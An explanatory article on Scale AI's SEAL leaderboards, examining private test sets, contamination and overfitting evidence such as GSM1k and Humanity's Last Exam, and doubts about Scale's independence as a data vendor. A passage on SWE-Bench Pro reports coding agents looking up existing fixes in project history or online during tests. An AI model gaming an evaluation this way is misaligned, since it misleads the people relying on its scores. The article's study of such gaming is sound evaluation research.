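# Scale AI's private SEAL leaderboards and held-out test sets, and the doubts about their independence

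## What are the SEAL leaderboards, and why did Scale keep the questions secret?

The SEAL leaderboards rank large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The American company Scale AI has published them since May 2024 and named them after its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab, which develops the tests. Scale launched the rankings with questions that it kept secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers. Critics doubt that the rankings are independent because Scale sells training data to several of the developers it ranks, and because one of them, Meta, took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025.

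Scale was founded in 2016. According to Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, it first relied on large numbers of contractors to label text and images for earlier AI systems. Later it brought in better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Google, Meta and OpenAI became customers, paying Scale for human judgement. A language model first learns from a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and people then rate and correct its output until it writes good code or decent prose. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had paid Scale and similar firms billions of dollars for this second stage, known as post-training.

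A second business builds AI applications for companies and governments. In its review of 2025, Scale AI (2026) reported more than $1 billion in new business across the two. It also said that SEAL had produced 15 new benchmarks and run more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models that year. One of SEAL's best-known tests is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that Scale maintains with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Scale seems to be shifting its focus towards applications. It appointed Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as chief executive in July 2026, and Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted the appointment as a pivot to enterprise AI. In December, Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI labs, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

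### How a public test goes bad

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. But most benchmarks are public, with questions and answers on the same web that developers draw on for training text. Test questions or close copies of them can therefore end up in the training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to sharing an exam's problems and solutions with students beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

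A model is overfitted to a test when it scores higher on that test than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Contamination is one cause, but a developer can also overfit a model without the test questions entering its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing", in which the developer makes examples similar to the test questions, tunes the model to the answer format, or guesses what the grader rewards.

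A private set is a set of test questions that the evaluator does not publish. It protects well against web contamination, since a question that was never online cannot turn up in a web crawl. It is a weaker defence against benchmaxxing, because a developer who knows roughly what kind of question is on the test can still order a few thousand like it.

### The launch of May 2024

Scale set up SEAL in November 2023 and opened the leaderboards on 29 May 2024. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) named four faults in existing testing:

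- Good test sets that were free of contamination and overfitting were scarce.
- Developers reported their results inconsistently.
- Community rankings did not check whether their human judges knew the subject.
- Developers lacked good tools for studying results and improving their models without overfitting.

Scale's remedies were private questions, published methods and subject experts it had interviewed and tested. Its remedy for the fourth fault was a product, Scale Evaluation, which it released in the same announcement.

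Scale announced rankings based on "curated private datasets that can't be gamed". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, endorsed the approach, arguing that companies have an incentive to game leaderboards, so outsiders such as Scale should test models with private questions. But a footnote acknowledged that a developer might log the questions as they passed through its servers, so Scale would by default list a model only the first time its developer's models were tested on a given set of prompts.

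The first rankings covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, on sets of roughly 1,000 examples, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) listed the top scores and noted that some models were missing, including Cohere's models and xAI's Grok.

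| Domain | How Scale graded it | Leading scores at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | People compared two models' answers for correctness, efficiency, readability and adherence to the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo Preview 1155, GPT-4o 1144, Gemini 1.5 Pro 1112 |
| Spanish | People compared answers, using 16 criteria | GPT-4o 1139, Gemini 1.5 Pro 1129 |
| Instruction following | People rated answers on 12 criteria and compared them | GPT-4o 88.57, GPT-4 Turbo Preview 87.64, Llama 3 70B 85.55 |
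| Maths | Answer key | Claude 3 Opus 95.19, GPT-4 Turbo Preview 95.10, GPT-4o 94.85 |

The four-figure scores come from a variant of Elo, the chess rating system, which turns wins and losses into a number that is meaningful only relative to the other competitors. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* also describes instruction following as a contest between pairs of models. But the instruction-following scores that SiliconANGLE printed are on a scale from 0 to 100, so that ranking was probably based on the ratings against criteria.

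Some of the leads were very small. Scale declared the top three coding models joint first because their scores were too close to separate at 95% confidence. Claude 3 Opus, which SiliconANGLE called the undisputed winner in maths, led by 0.09 points, or about one problem, and Scale's table lists a margin of error of 1.21 points either way.

Maths was also the only one of the four domains with right answers in the ordinary sense. In the other three, Scale picked the judges whose opinions determined the ranking, and nobody outside the company could read the questions.

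### GSM1k, the main evidence for secrecy

Scale needed to show that public tests were misleading people. In a 2024 conference talk, *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models*, Summer Yue, then Scale's director of safety and standards, took this as established and described open test sets as "empirically overfitted". The best support came from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), a study of which Yue was a senior author. It rebuilt a well-known public maths test from scratch and checked whether models did worse on the rebuilt version.

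The public test was GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems require only basic arithmetic, and by June 2024 the top models were getting more than 95% of them right.

To make GSM1k, its copy of GSM8k, Scale showed annotators three GSM8k problems of the same difficulty, measured in solution steps, and asked them to write a new problem with that many steps. They could not use a language model. Reviewers checked the problems, and other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Scale discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this second solving and 1,375 after a further audit. Scale then cut the set to 1,205 so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8k's, because large numbers are harder for models.

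The whole argument depends on the two sets being equally hard, and Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways.

- **Telling them apart.** Nineteen annotators who had not written any problems looked at groups of five, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for spotting the odd one out. They managed it 21.83% of the time over 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%.
- **Solving them at speed.** Fourteen annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.36 on GSM1k and 4.07 on GSM8k, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.
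- **Older models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which learned from data that predates GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets.

These checks are decent but not conclusive. Fourteen people is a small group, and the difference between 4.36 and 4.07 is well within the variation between individuals. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, treats the two sets as only approximately interchangeable, and only to the extent that the matching is complete. Zhang and colleagues concede this too.

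They then ran both tests on a large number of models between April and July 2024. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and of Mistral's models did better on GSM8k than on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models also did much worse on GSM1k, which suggests that their makers had been trying to raise their GSM8k scores.

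An overfitted model could still solve problems it had not seen. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

### Was it memorisation?

A drop on new questions shows overfitting without showing the cause. To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text (a token), and it tends to assign higher ones to text it saw in training. For a test item of *c* characters they computed

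$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

that is, the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, summed and divided by the item's length. Models that found GSM8k more probable tended to have larger gaps between the two tests.

The paper is inconsistent about how strong the link is. The abstract gives r squared as 0.36, which would mean a correlation of 0.6. The analysis section gives 0.36 as the rank correlation, with a p-value of 0.03, which would mean the link accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. The weaker reading looks right, because Zhang and colleagues also report another rank measure, Kendall's tau, at 0.29, and tau is usually around two thirds of the measure behind the 0.36 figure.

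There were exceptions in both directions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the most overfitted models, assigned a relatively low probability to the GSM8k text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward training exposed it to the reasoning steps without the problems themselves. The Llemma models showed almost no overfitting, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8k items. Contamination was probably one cause of overfitting, alongside others such as training on similar problems or choosing the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark.

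### Why the result cuts both ways

The GSM1k results for Phi and Mistral supported Scale's argument for keeping questions secret. Anyone who compared models on the public test would have overrated these two families, and only testing on fresh questions revealed the error.

But Scale had built its leaderboards to rank frontier models, the most capable ones available, and in that group the GPT, Gemini and Claude models scored about the same on both tests. Some Claude models did slightly better on the new one. This evidence suggests that the public scores were reasonably reliable for a customer choosing between the leading models in 2024.

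Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Frontier developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of their data, or their models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. They lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, GSM1k showed that contamination no longer affected frontier models' scores on this test, not that the models were free of it. A model that solves 95% of new school problems can gain at most five points from memory. The same ceiling soon made the private test uninformative as well. In the final table of Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which was built on GSM1k, the top seven models are within two points of one another.

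### Newer evidence

The GSM1k result covers 2024 models on a school arithmetic test. Evidence from 2026, on harder tests, is less favorable to the frontier developers.

In February 2026 OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug fixes in open-source software. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered of the tasks. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human fix or details of the task text word for word. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but didn't estimate how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so the finding shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this affected their scores. OpenAI judged the effect serious enough to stop reporting results on the benchmark.

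Two smaller studies also found signs of contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and estimated that 13.8% were contaminated. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones.

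*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a sequel to GSM1k. It tested four open base models, which have had only the first stage of training, by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. Some then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8k test set, against 0.8% to 5.1% for the other three. When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced items, its GSM8k score fell from 91.21 to 17.21, and it dropped from first to last of the four across 20 benchmarks. That penalty is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. This is far more direct evidence of contamination than Scale had in 2024, but it concerns open base models, not the finished commercial products that lead most rankings.

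So the case for unpublished questions is stronger now than when Scale first made it. But secrecy does not improve the quality of the questions, which has been a problem in one of SEAL's own benchmarks. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a SEAL test on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Later in 2026 it audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, for instance because the grading rejects correct solutions or enforces requirements missing from the instructions, and it withdraws the recommendation. OpenAI could find these flaws because Scale had published 731 of the tasks, whereas outsiders could not check the questions behind the first SEAL leaderboards.

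## Do private questions stay private when labs' own servers must answer them?

When a private test is run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model's developer receives the full text of every question, even if the questions have never been on the web. These models are closed, meaning their developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so nobody else can run a copy. An evaluator has to send each question to the developer's servers through an API, the interface that accepts prompts and returns answers.

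Before test prompts sent to a developer's servers can affect a score, the developer must log them, pick them out of its ordinary traffic, and train its next model on them with correct answers. Evaluators do not normally send the answers, so the developer must work them out by paying experts or asking a stronger model. Answers to school arithmetic cost almost nothing to get. A test that people grade by preference has no answer key, but the logged prompts would still help the developer tune its model to score well on the test.

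In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast testing models through a developer's API with the SAT, the American college entrance test. SAT candidates also see the questions, but they can remember only so much and rarely share much of it, whereas a developer can store every question in full. NIST, the US standards agency, avoids this problem in its face recognition tests because vendors submit their algorithms and NIST keeps the test images to itself. Scale can likewise run models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama 3, without sharing its questions, but it can't do this with closed models.

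There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has trained on SEAL's questions, but such evidence would be hard to find. Truong and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot check whether a model has been exposed to test questions they cannot read.

### The first-time rule

Under Scale's first-time rule, a model's result counts only if its developer has not encountered the prompts before, through any of its models. Once Scale has tested GPT-4o, the prompts may be in OpenAI's logs, so results on them don't count for OpenAI's later models.

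Applied strictly, this rule would have prevented every developer ranked at launch from entering a new model until Scale AI wrote new prompts. Scale said it would aim to refresh the leaderboards several times a year. It also made an exception for "major launches where we believe the overfitting risks are low", and said it would grey out those models and add a note about the risk. Scale did not explain in the announcement how it would judge the risk, and developers gain most from a high score during a major launch.

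Scale needed the exception almost immediately. Its maths board, which it retired in January 2025, lists scores on the private arithmetic test GSM1k for three versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro (April, May and August 2024) and two of GPT-4o (May and August). Scale had been sending GSM1k to closed models since April 2024, so Google and OpenAI had received the questions before the August versions came out. Scale may have greyed those entries out. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 90.54 to 92.28 and then 94.69, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.83 points, less than its margin of error. Gemini's rise is more likely to be ordinary improvement, but training on logged questions would look the same in the scores.

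### GSM1k's reserve and release date

To test closed models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send them the questions by API, and they acknowledged relying on a "belief" that providers do not typically train on such data. The belief is reasonable, since businesses send confidential material through the same APIs and would leave a developer that misused it. But the test's secrecy still depends on the companies being tested. Scale AI acknowledged this on its maths leaderboard, where it wrote that the risk falls "as long as model developers are mindful" not to train on variations of the questions.

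The format of the prompts probably made them easy to recognise. Each one opened with five worked examples from the training set of GSM8k, the public test that GSM1k imitates. A developer that searched its logs for GSM8k text would have found the GSM1k questions attached to it. The same format might have kept the questions out of training data, because developers commonly delete text that overlaps with known benchmarks.

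Zhang and colleagues held back a small number of problems that had passed every quality check but were not in the final test. If GSM1k leaked, a model trained on it should do worse on these reserve problems. They did not say how many they held back. If the reserve came from the 170 problems that passed the final audit but missed the final cut, it would be poor at detecting a leak. For a model that solves 95% of the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.5 points between 170 reserve problems and the 1,205 in the test, while memorizing the test could raise its score by at most five points. The reserve problems may also have been slightly harder, since the cut tended to remove problems with large answers. Running the reserve on a closed model would also expose those problems to the lab that operates it.

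A better idea was to keep the questions private for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k once three open models of different lineages reached 95% on it, or in June 2025, whichever came first. Scale seems to have kept the promise. Its *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, contains a file that co-author Jeff Da added in about March 2025, although the repository may have become public later. Publication lets outsiders check the questions behind an old ranking when there is little reason left to keep them secret.

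### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) reverses the arrangement, with most of its known questions public and a private set to check the scores on them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale introduced the exam in a 2025 preprint by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the private set as a way to detect overfitting and gaming.

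In principle, the private set of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a very good check. The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so it is hard to write comparable questions later. The private questions went through the same selection, and Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes them as equal to the public ones in quality and difficulty.

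The size of the private set is unclear. The *Nature* paper reports more than 70,000 attempted submissions, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. These were narrowed to 6,000 candidates, and then to 2,500 public questions plus a private set whose size the paper does not give. If all the private questions came from those candidates, there are at most about 3,500, and probably far fewer, since reviewers must have rejected some.

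CAIS and Scale appear never to have published a score on the private set. The leaderboard page, last updated in August 2025, states that Scale does not report any "at this time", and the main results in *Nature* are all for the public questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, the page for the exam's first version, has the same statement. (Scale has published its research under the name Scale Labs since March 2026.)

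The missing private-set scores would be useful because results rose after the questions were released. The *Nature* paper lists models released after that date separately because their developers had access to the exam. OpenAI's o1, which came out before the questions, scored 8.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which came out after, scored 21.6% and 25.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet also came out after but scored only 7.8%, so access did not guarantee a higher score. Better reasoning may explain most of the increase, but that is a guess, which a private-set score for GPT-5 would help test.

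Other evaluators do report such results. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, has published 30% of its cases and includes the private 70% in all its reported scores. Its researchers also deliberately contaminated two models to see the effect on scores. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the published cases and expert recommendations in its prompt, and they trained a small open model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on 330 published examples. Both were nearly perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A private set can therefore expose large-scale cheating, but a model that had picked up a few dozen questions from the web would be much harder to catch.

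#### How much inflation could the private set detect?

Suppose that HLE had 500 private questions and that a model scored about 50%. If both sets are random draws from the same pool, the 95% margin on the difference between the two scores is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2500}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 percentage points. A developer could inflate its score by less than that and the check would usually miss it. Since the model would have got half of the memorised questions right anyway, a gain of 4.8 points corresponds to memorising about 240 of the 2,500 public questions. Even with 3,500 private questions the margin would be 2.6 points. That is still enough to change the order of two closely ranked models.

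#### Have the labs already seen the private questions?

Some developers probably received the private questions before the exam existed, though this is an inference from how the organisers built it. They tested every candidate question on several frontier models before any human reviewed it, and most frontier models were closed. The private questions must have gone through the same filter. By the logic of Scale's own first-time rule, the prompts are no longer new to those developers' later models.

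The exposure is less serious than a full leak. The developers would have received the questions without answers, mixed in with tens of thousands of rejected attempts, and models at the time could not solve them. Writing an answer key would have taken a lot of expert labour.

Grading could expose the answers as well as the questions. For the public questions, Scale used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each response with the correct answer, which means sending OpenAI the answer. That does no harm when the answer is already online, but if Scale graded private questions the same way, it would give the answer key to a company on the leaderboard. An evaluator can avoid this by running an open model as the judge on its own machines.

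#### HLE-Rolling and HLE (Diamond)

The private set is also getting smaller. CAIS maintains a revised version of the exam called HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the HLE-Rolling release of 17 September 2026 replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. This keeps the public exam difficult but makes the transferred questions public. If the organisers moved the hardest ones, the remaining private questions are easier on average than before. Comparing a contaminated model's public and private scores would then understate how much contamination had inflated the public one.

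By October 2026 Scale's main leaderboard page featured a version called HLE (Diamond). The page gives it the original exam's subtitle but doesn't define it. The name may follow GPQA Diamond, a carefully checked subset of another expert-level test. HLE (Diamond) is probably a selection of roughly 1,000 questions, because about that many would produce the reported margin of error of 3.07 points on a score of 53.2%. The same calculation correctly gives about 2,500 questions for the older HLE board. The margins don't show whether any of the Diamond questions are private, which matters a great deal for interpreting the scores.

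### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale went further with its programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, by publishing scores on private material. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* divides the test's 1,865 tasks into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Source of the code | Scale's plan for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | Open-source projects | Public leaderboard |
| Private | 276 | 18 codebases belonging to startups | Separate leaderboard |
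| Held-out | 858 | Other open-source projects | No publication |

At first, both leading models did worse on the startups' code. GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. Scale Labs took the lower scores as a more realistic measure of how well the models cope with unfamiliar code. But the drops don't measure contamination, because the startups' tasks may be harder, and Scale did not match them to the public ones as it had matched GSM1k to GSM8k. The samples are also small. Claude's drop of 4.9 points is within its margin of error of about 5.4 points, so it could be due to chance, but GPT-5's drop of 8.2 points is too large for that. The held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they come from open-source projects, as the public tasks do, but Scale decided not to publish the results on them.

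Scores on the public part then rose quickly, with OpenAI reporting that frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In September 2026 the AI vendor Morph was still listing results on the startups' code and reporting that scores dropped sharply there. But by 22 October Scale's main page no longer had a board for the startups' code. It had two boards for a second version of the test, SWE-Bench Pro V2, both using public repositories. The top score on the full V2 board was 99.4%. The private board's absence is unfortunate, because a private comparison would have been most informative when the public score was nearly perfect.

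Coding agents can also find answers during the test itself, even if their training data is uncontaminated. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reported that agents could look up existing fixes in a project's history or online. CAIS closed those routes for its own runs and warned that more capable models might find others. The effect on published scores is uncertain. With the routes closed, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% on OpenAI's own agent software, below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. Differences in agent software could account for gaps of this size. Using code that was never online prevents agents from finding fixes through a web search, but they could still find one in the project history if the evaluator left it there.

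Scale had dealt with a related problem in HLE. In spring 2025 it looked for questions that models answered correctly with web search and incorrectly without it. People then reviewed these questions, and Scale removed the ones whose answers were easy to find. That procedure cannot stop an agent from finding the exam's own answers, which CAIS and Scale had put online.

### From private to mixed

In 2024, Scale AI's *Leaderboards* page described all the datasets as private and impossible to game. The October 2026 page, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, describes both private datasets, "to prevent overfitting", and open-source ones, for comparability. It does not label which leaderboards use which kind.

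Several of the test sets are evidently not private. Besides HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI has put task sets for two of its SWE Atlas coding leaderboards in a public registry: 124 tasks on understanding a codebase and 90 on writing tests. The registry, run by Harbor, also lists 600 tasks for HiL-Bench, a Scale test of whether agents ask for missing information. There are good reasons to publish such tasks, since agent tests are complicated to run and other people need the materials to reproduce a result or find a broken task. But a developer can also train on published tasks without having to search its logs for them.

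The meaning of the leaderboards' warning marks has also changed. Under the 2024 rule, a greyed-out entry meant that the developer might have seen the prompts before. On the SWE-Bench Pro board, it means that Scale capped the model's spending and limited it to 50 turns, and an asterisk means that the model ran in a program called mini-swe-agent. Asterisks on the SWE Atlas boards must mean something else, because they mark entries run in Claude Code or Codex, but the main page doesn't explain them.

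The first-time rule is still at the bottom of the page, in capital letters and without the exception for major launches. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both appear on the SWE Atlas board for refactoring, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon both appear on one for spoken conversation. The rule allows both models from a developer if Scale tested them together or wrote new prompts in between. On a public test the rule has no purpose, because the developer can read the questions at any time. If the prompts are private and Scale reused them, the rule as written excludes the later model. The page does not give enough information to tell which case applies.

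## Can a company that sells training data to AI labs grade their models fairly?

A test can stay perfectly secret and still favour some models, because a developer doesn't need to see Scale's questions to benefit from buying its data. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, made this argument in the blog post track of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They described three ways in which a data vendor's business could bias its rankings: money, training tasks that resemble the test, and annotators who work on both. (Annotators are the people who write and rate examples for a vendor.)

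They did not accuse Scale of any of this. They noted, under a diagram of how the bias would arise, that they didn't see the effect in SEAL's rankings at the time. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders did not know how much each developer had bought from Scale or how a neutral judge would have ranked the models, so they could not have recognised a modest bias.

### Money, tasks and taste

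A vendor has a financial reason to please its customers, and it can do so without altering scores, for example by choosing subjects in which a customer's model is strong. Bansal and Maini worry that smaller developers, who cannot afford to influence an evaluator, would lose out. But Scale had several rival customers. Flattering OpenAI would have annoyed Google and Meta, and rankings that nobody believed would have been useless as advertising. The incentive is probably to favour customers as a group over developers that buy nothing.

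Overlapping tasks are a problem even if everyone is honest. The same company decides what a hard coding question looks like for both its tests and its training data, so a customer could buy thousands of tasks that resemble the test. The paper's example is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Google trained its Gemma models on conversations from the site, which Bansal and Maini describe as a way to raise the models' ratings. They acknowledge that the Arena's operator was not a data vendor, so the example is evidence that such data is useful but not that vendors pass it on.

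The argument about annotators is that they may prefer a model trained on their own answers, even if they grade in good faith and don't know whose model it is. People who write example answers for a living develop views about tone, structure and how much to explain, and a model trained on their answers picks these up.

How much each of these matters depends on how the test is graded:

| Source of bias | Answer key or automatic tests | Preference grading | Rubric grading |
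|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Through the choice of questions and test settings | Also through the choice of judges | Also through the choice of criteria |
| Similar tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators' taste | Hardly at all | Directly | Through the wording of criteria and the judging of borderline answers |

Judges' taste should barely affect scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where each question has a correct answer, or SWE-Bench Pro, where software checks the code. But it could have affected scores on three of the four original leaderboards. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, the coding judges considered "overall quality" as well as correctness, and the Spanish criteria included style.

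Some advantages of this kind are fair. If Scale's coding tasks make a model better at coding in general, it deserves a higher score. A model that has learned what Scale's annotators like deserves its rating if ordinary users like the same things. The ranking is biased only to the extent that the gains disappear with other tasks or other judges.

### A simulation with two vendors

Bansal and Maini tested the taste argument using language models in place of people. GPT-4o acted as one vendor's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as another's. They chose these models because Chatbot Arena rated them almost equally, so neither vendor had more competent annotators.

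GPT-4o and Claude each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. The two copies answered 805 new queries, and both GPT-4o and Claude judged which copy had answered better. The vendors revealed nothing about the test, so the experiment was meant to separate the judges' preferences from the effects of any overlap in tasks.

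| Judge | Votes for GPT-4o's pupil | Votes for Claude's pupil | Elo ratings, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 | 1003 and 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 | 959 and 1040 |

Each judge rated its own student model higher than the other judge did. Switching judges changed each student model's rating by 44 points, about the gap between first and third place on Scale's original coding leaderboard.

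Bansal and Maini then calculated a "self-bias" for each judge. For judge A with pupil *M*<sub>A</sub>, it is

$$\frac{\text{A's votes for } M_A - \text{B's votes for } M_A}{\text{A's votes for } M_A + \text{B's votes for } M_A} \times 100$$

GPT-4o's self-bias is 93/721, or 12.9%, and Claude's is 93/885, or 10.5%. The suggested explanation is that the two judges may differ in how they evaluate or in how strongly they favour their own output, but the formula can't show that. Both judges cast 803 votes, and every vote that one pupil lost went to the other, so the numerators had to be equal. GPT-4o's self-bias is higher only because its pupil was less popular overall, which makes the denominator smaller.

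GPT-4o's preference for its own pupil is also well within chance. If its 803 votes had been coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 407 to 396 would have occurred about 70% of the time. Claude's split of 489 to 314 is far too lopsided to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily show bias, since Claude's pupil may have been better.

The two judges did disagree by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o's pupil won 50.7% of the votes from GPT-4o and 39.1% from Claude. But the data can't show which judge was biased:

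- If the pupils were equally good, GPT-4o was fair and Claude was biased.
- If Claude's pupil deserved 61% of the votes, Claude was fair and GPT-4o was biased.
- If the truth was somewhere in between, both were biased.

Neither judge may have favoured its pupil just because it was its pupil. Two judges whose tastes differed for unrelated reasons would still have an even chance of disagreeing in this direction. A third judge with no pupil in the contest, or several more pairs of vendors, would have made the result much more informative.

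The underlying idea is still plausible. Bansal and Maini cite earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. The simulation shows a way bias could arise, but it isn't much use for estimating how large the bias is in SEAL. Each model trained in the simulation learned from a single source, whereas a frontier developer combines data from several vendors with its own. Scale's annotators are also a large and varied group, whose tastes should partly cancel out. On the other hand, vendors sell human ratings as well as example answers, and ratings teach a model its judges' taste more directly.

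### SEAL Showdown, where Scale's contributors vote

The annotator argument applies most directly to SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that Scale opened in September 2025. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) explains that the voters are contributors on Outlier, the platform through which Scale hires people for training-data work. Scale gives them free access to leading models in an app called Playground. During a chat, the app sometimes shows a second answer from another model, and they can vote for the one they prefer. Voting is optional and, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), unpaid.

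Scale presented Showdown as more representative than rankings that attract technology enthusiasts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the voters' median age as 31 and puts about a third of them in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few heavy users can't decide the ranking. But the voters are all Scale contributors, and Scale did not report how many had produced training data for the developers on the leaderboard.

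The app hides the models' names until the vote is over. This stops people from voting for a brand, but their taste still affects their votes because they can read the answers.

Scale also promised never to give outside parties the votes behind the ranking, and to wait 60 days before giving them similar data. The delay makes it harder to tune a model to the current month's conversations. It is much less useful against the bias that Bansal and Maini describe, because people's preferences in writing don't change much in two months. A customer who buys similar data after the delay can still learn what the voters like.

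#### Adjusting for style

Showdown does have a partial defence against taste. Scale estimates a strength, β, for each model, and predicts the chance that model 1 beats model 2 as

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \gamma^\top\phi)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The differences between the two answers in length, formatting and loading time are in φ, and γ measures how much voters care about each. Scale estimates γ separately to try to remove the effect of style from the strengths.

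Style matters a great deal to these voters. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In Scale AI's November 2025 *SEAL Showdown: Insights from GPT-5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked joint first without the adjustment for style and 12th with it.

The adjustment can correct only for the preferences that Scale measures, so tone, caution and the order of an explanation still affect the score. It may also correct too much, because longer thinking may make a model's answer both slower to load and better. Scale has good reasons to adjust for length, but a choice that can move a model by eleven places gives a lot of discretion to a company that does business with the labs it ranks.

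The results show no simple favouritism towards customers. In November, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat shared first place, but the company's reasoning model GPT-5, at its default setting, was 19th of 22 entries. Llama 4 Maverick, made by Meta, which by then owned part of Scale, was 18th.

GPT-5's low position surprised Scale, because the model did well on other benchmarks. To test whether the casual chat setting was responsible, Scale asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with its rivals. GPT-5 won fewer than half of the decided votes against 11 of 12 opponents, which makes the chat setting a less likely explanation. The voters' taste could still explain the result, because Scale again used annotators and did not report recruiting them from outside its own workforce.

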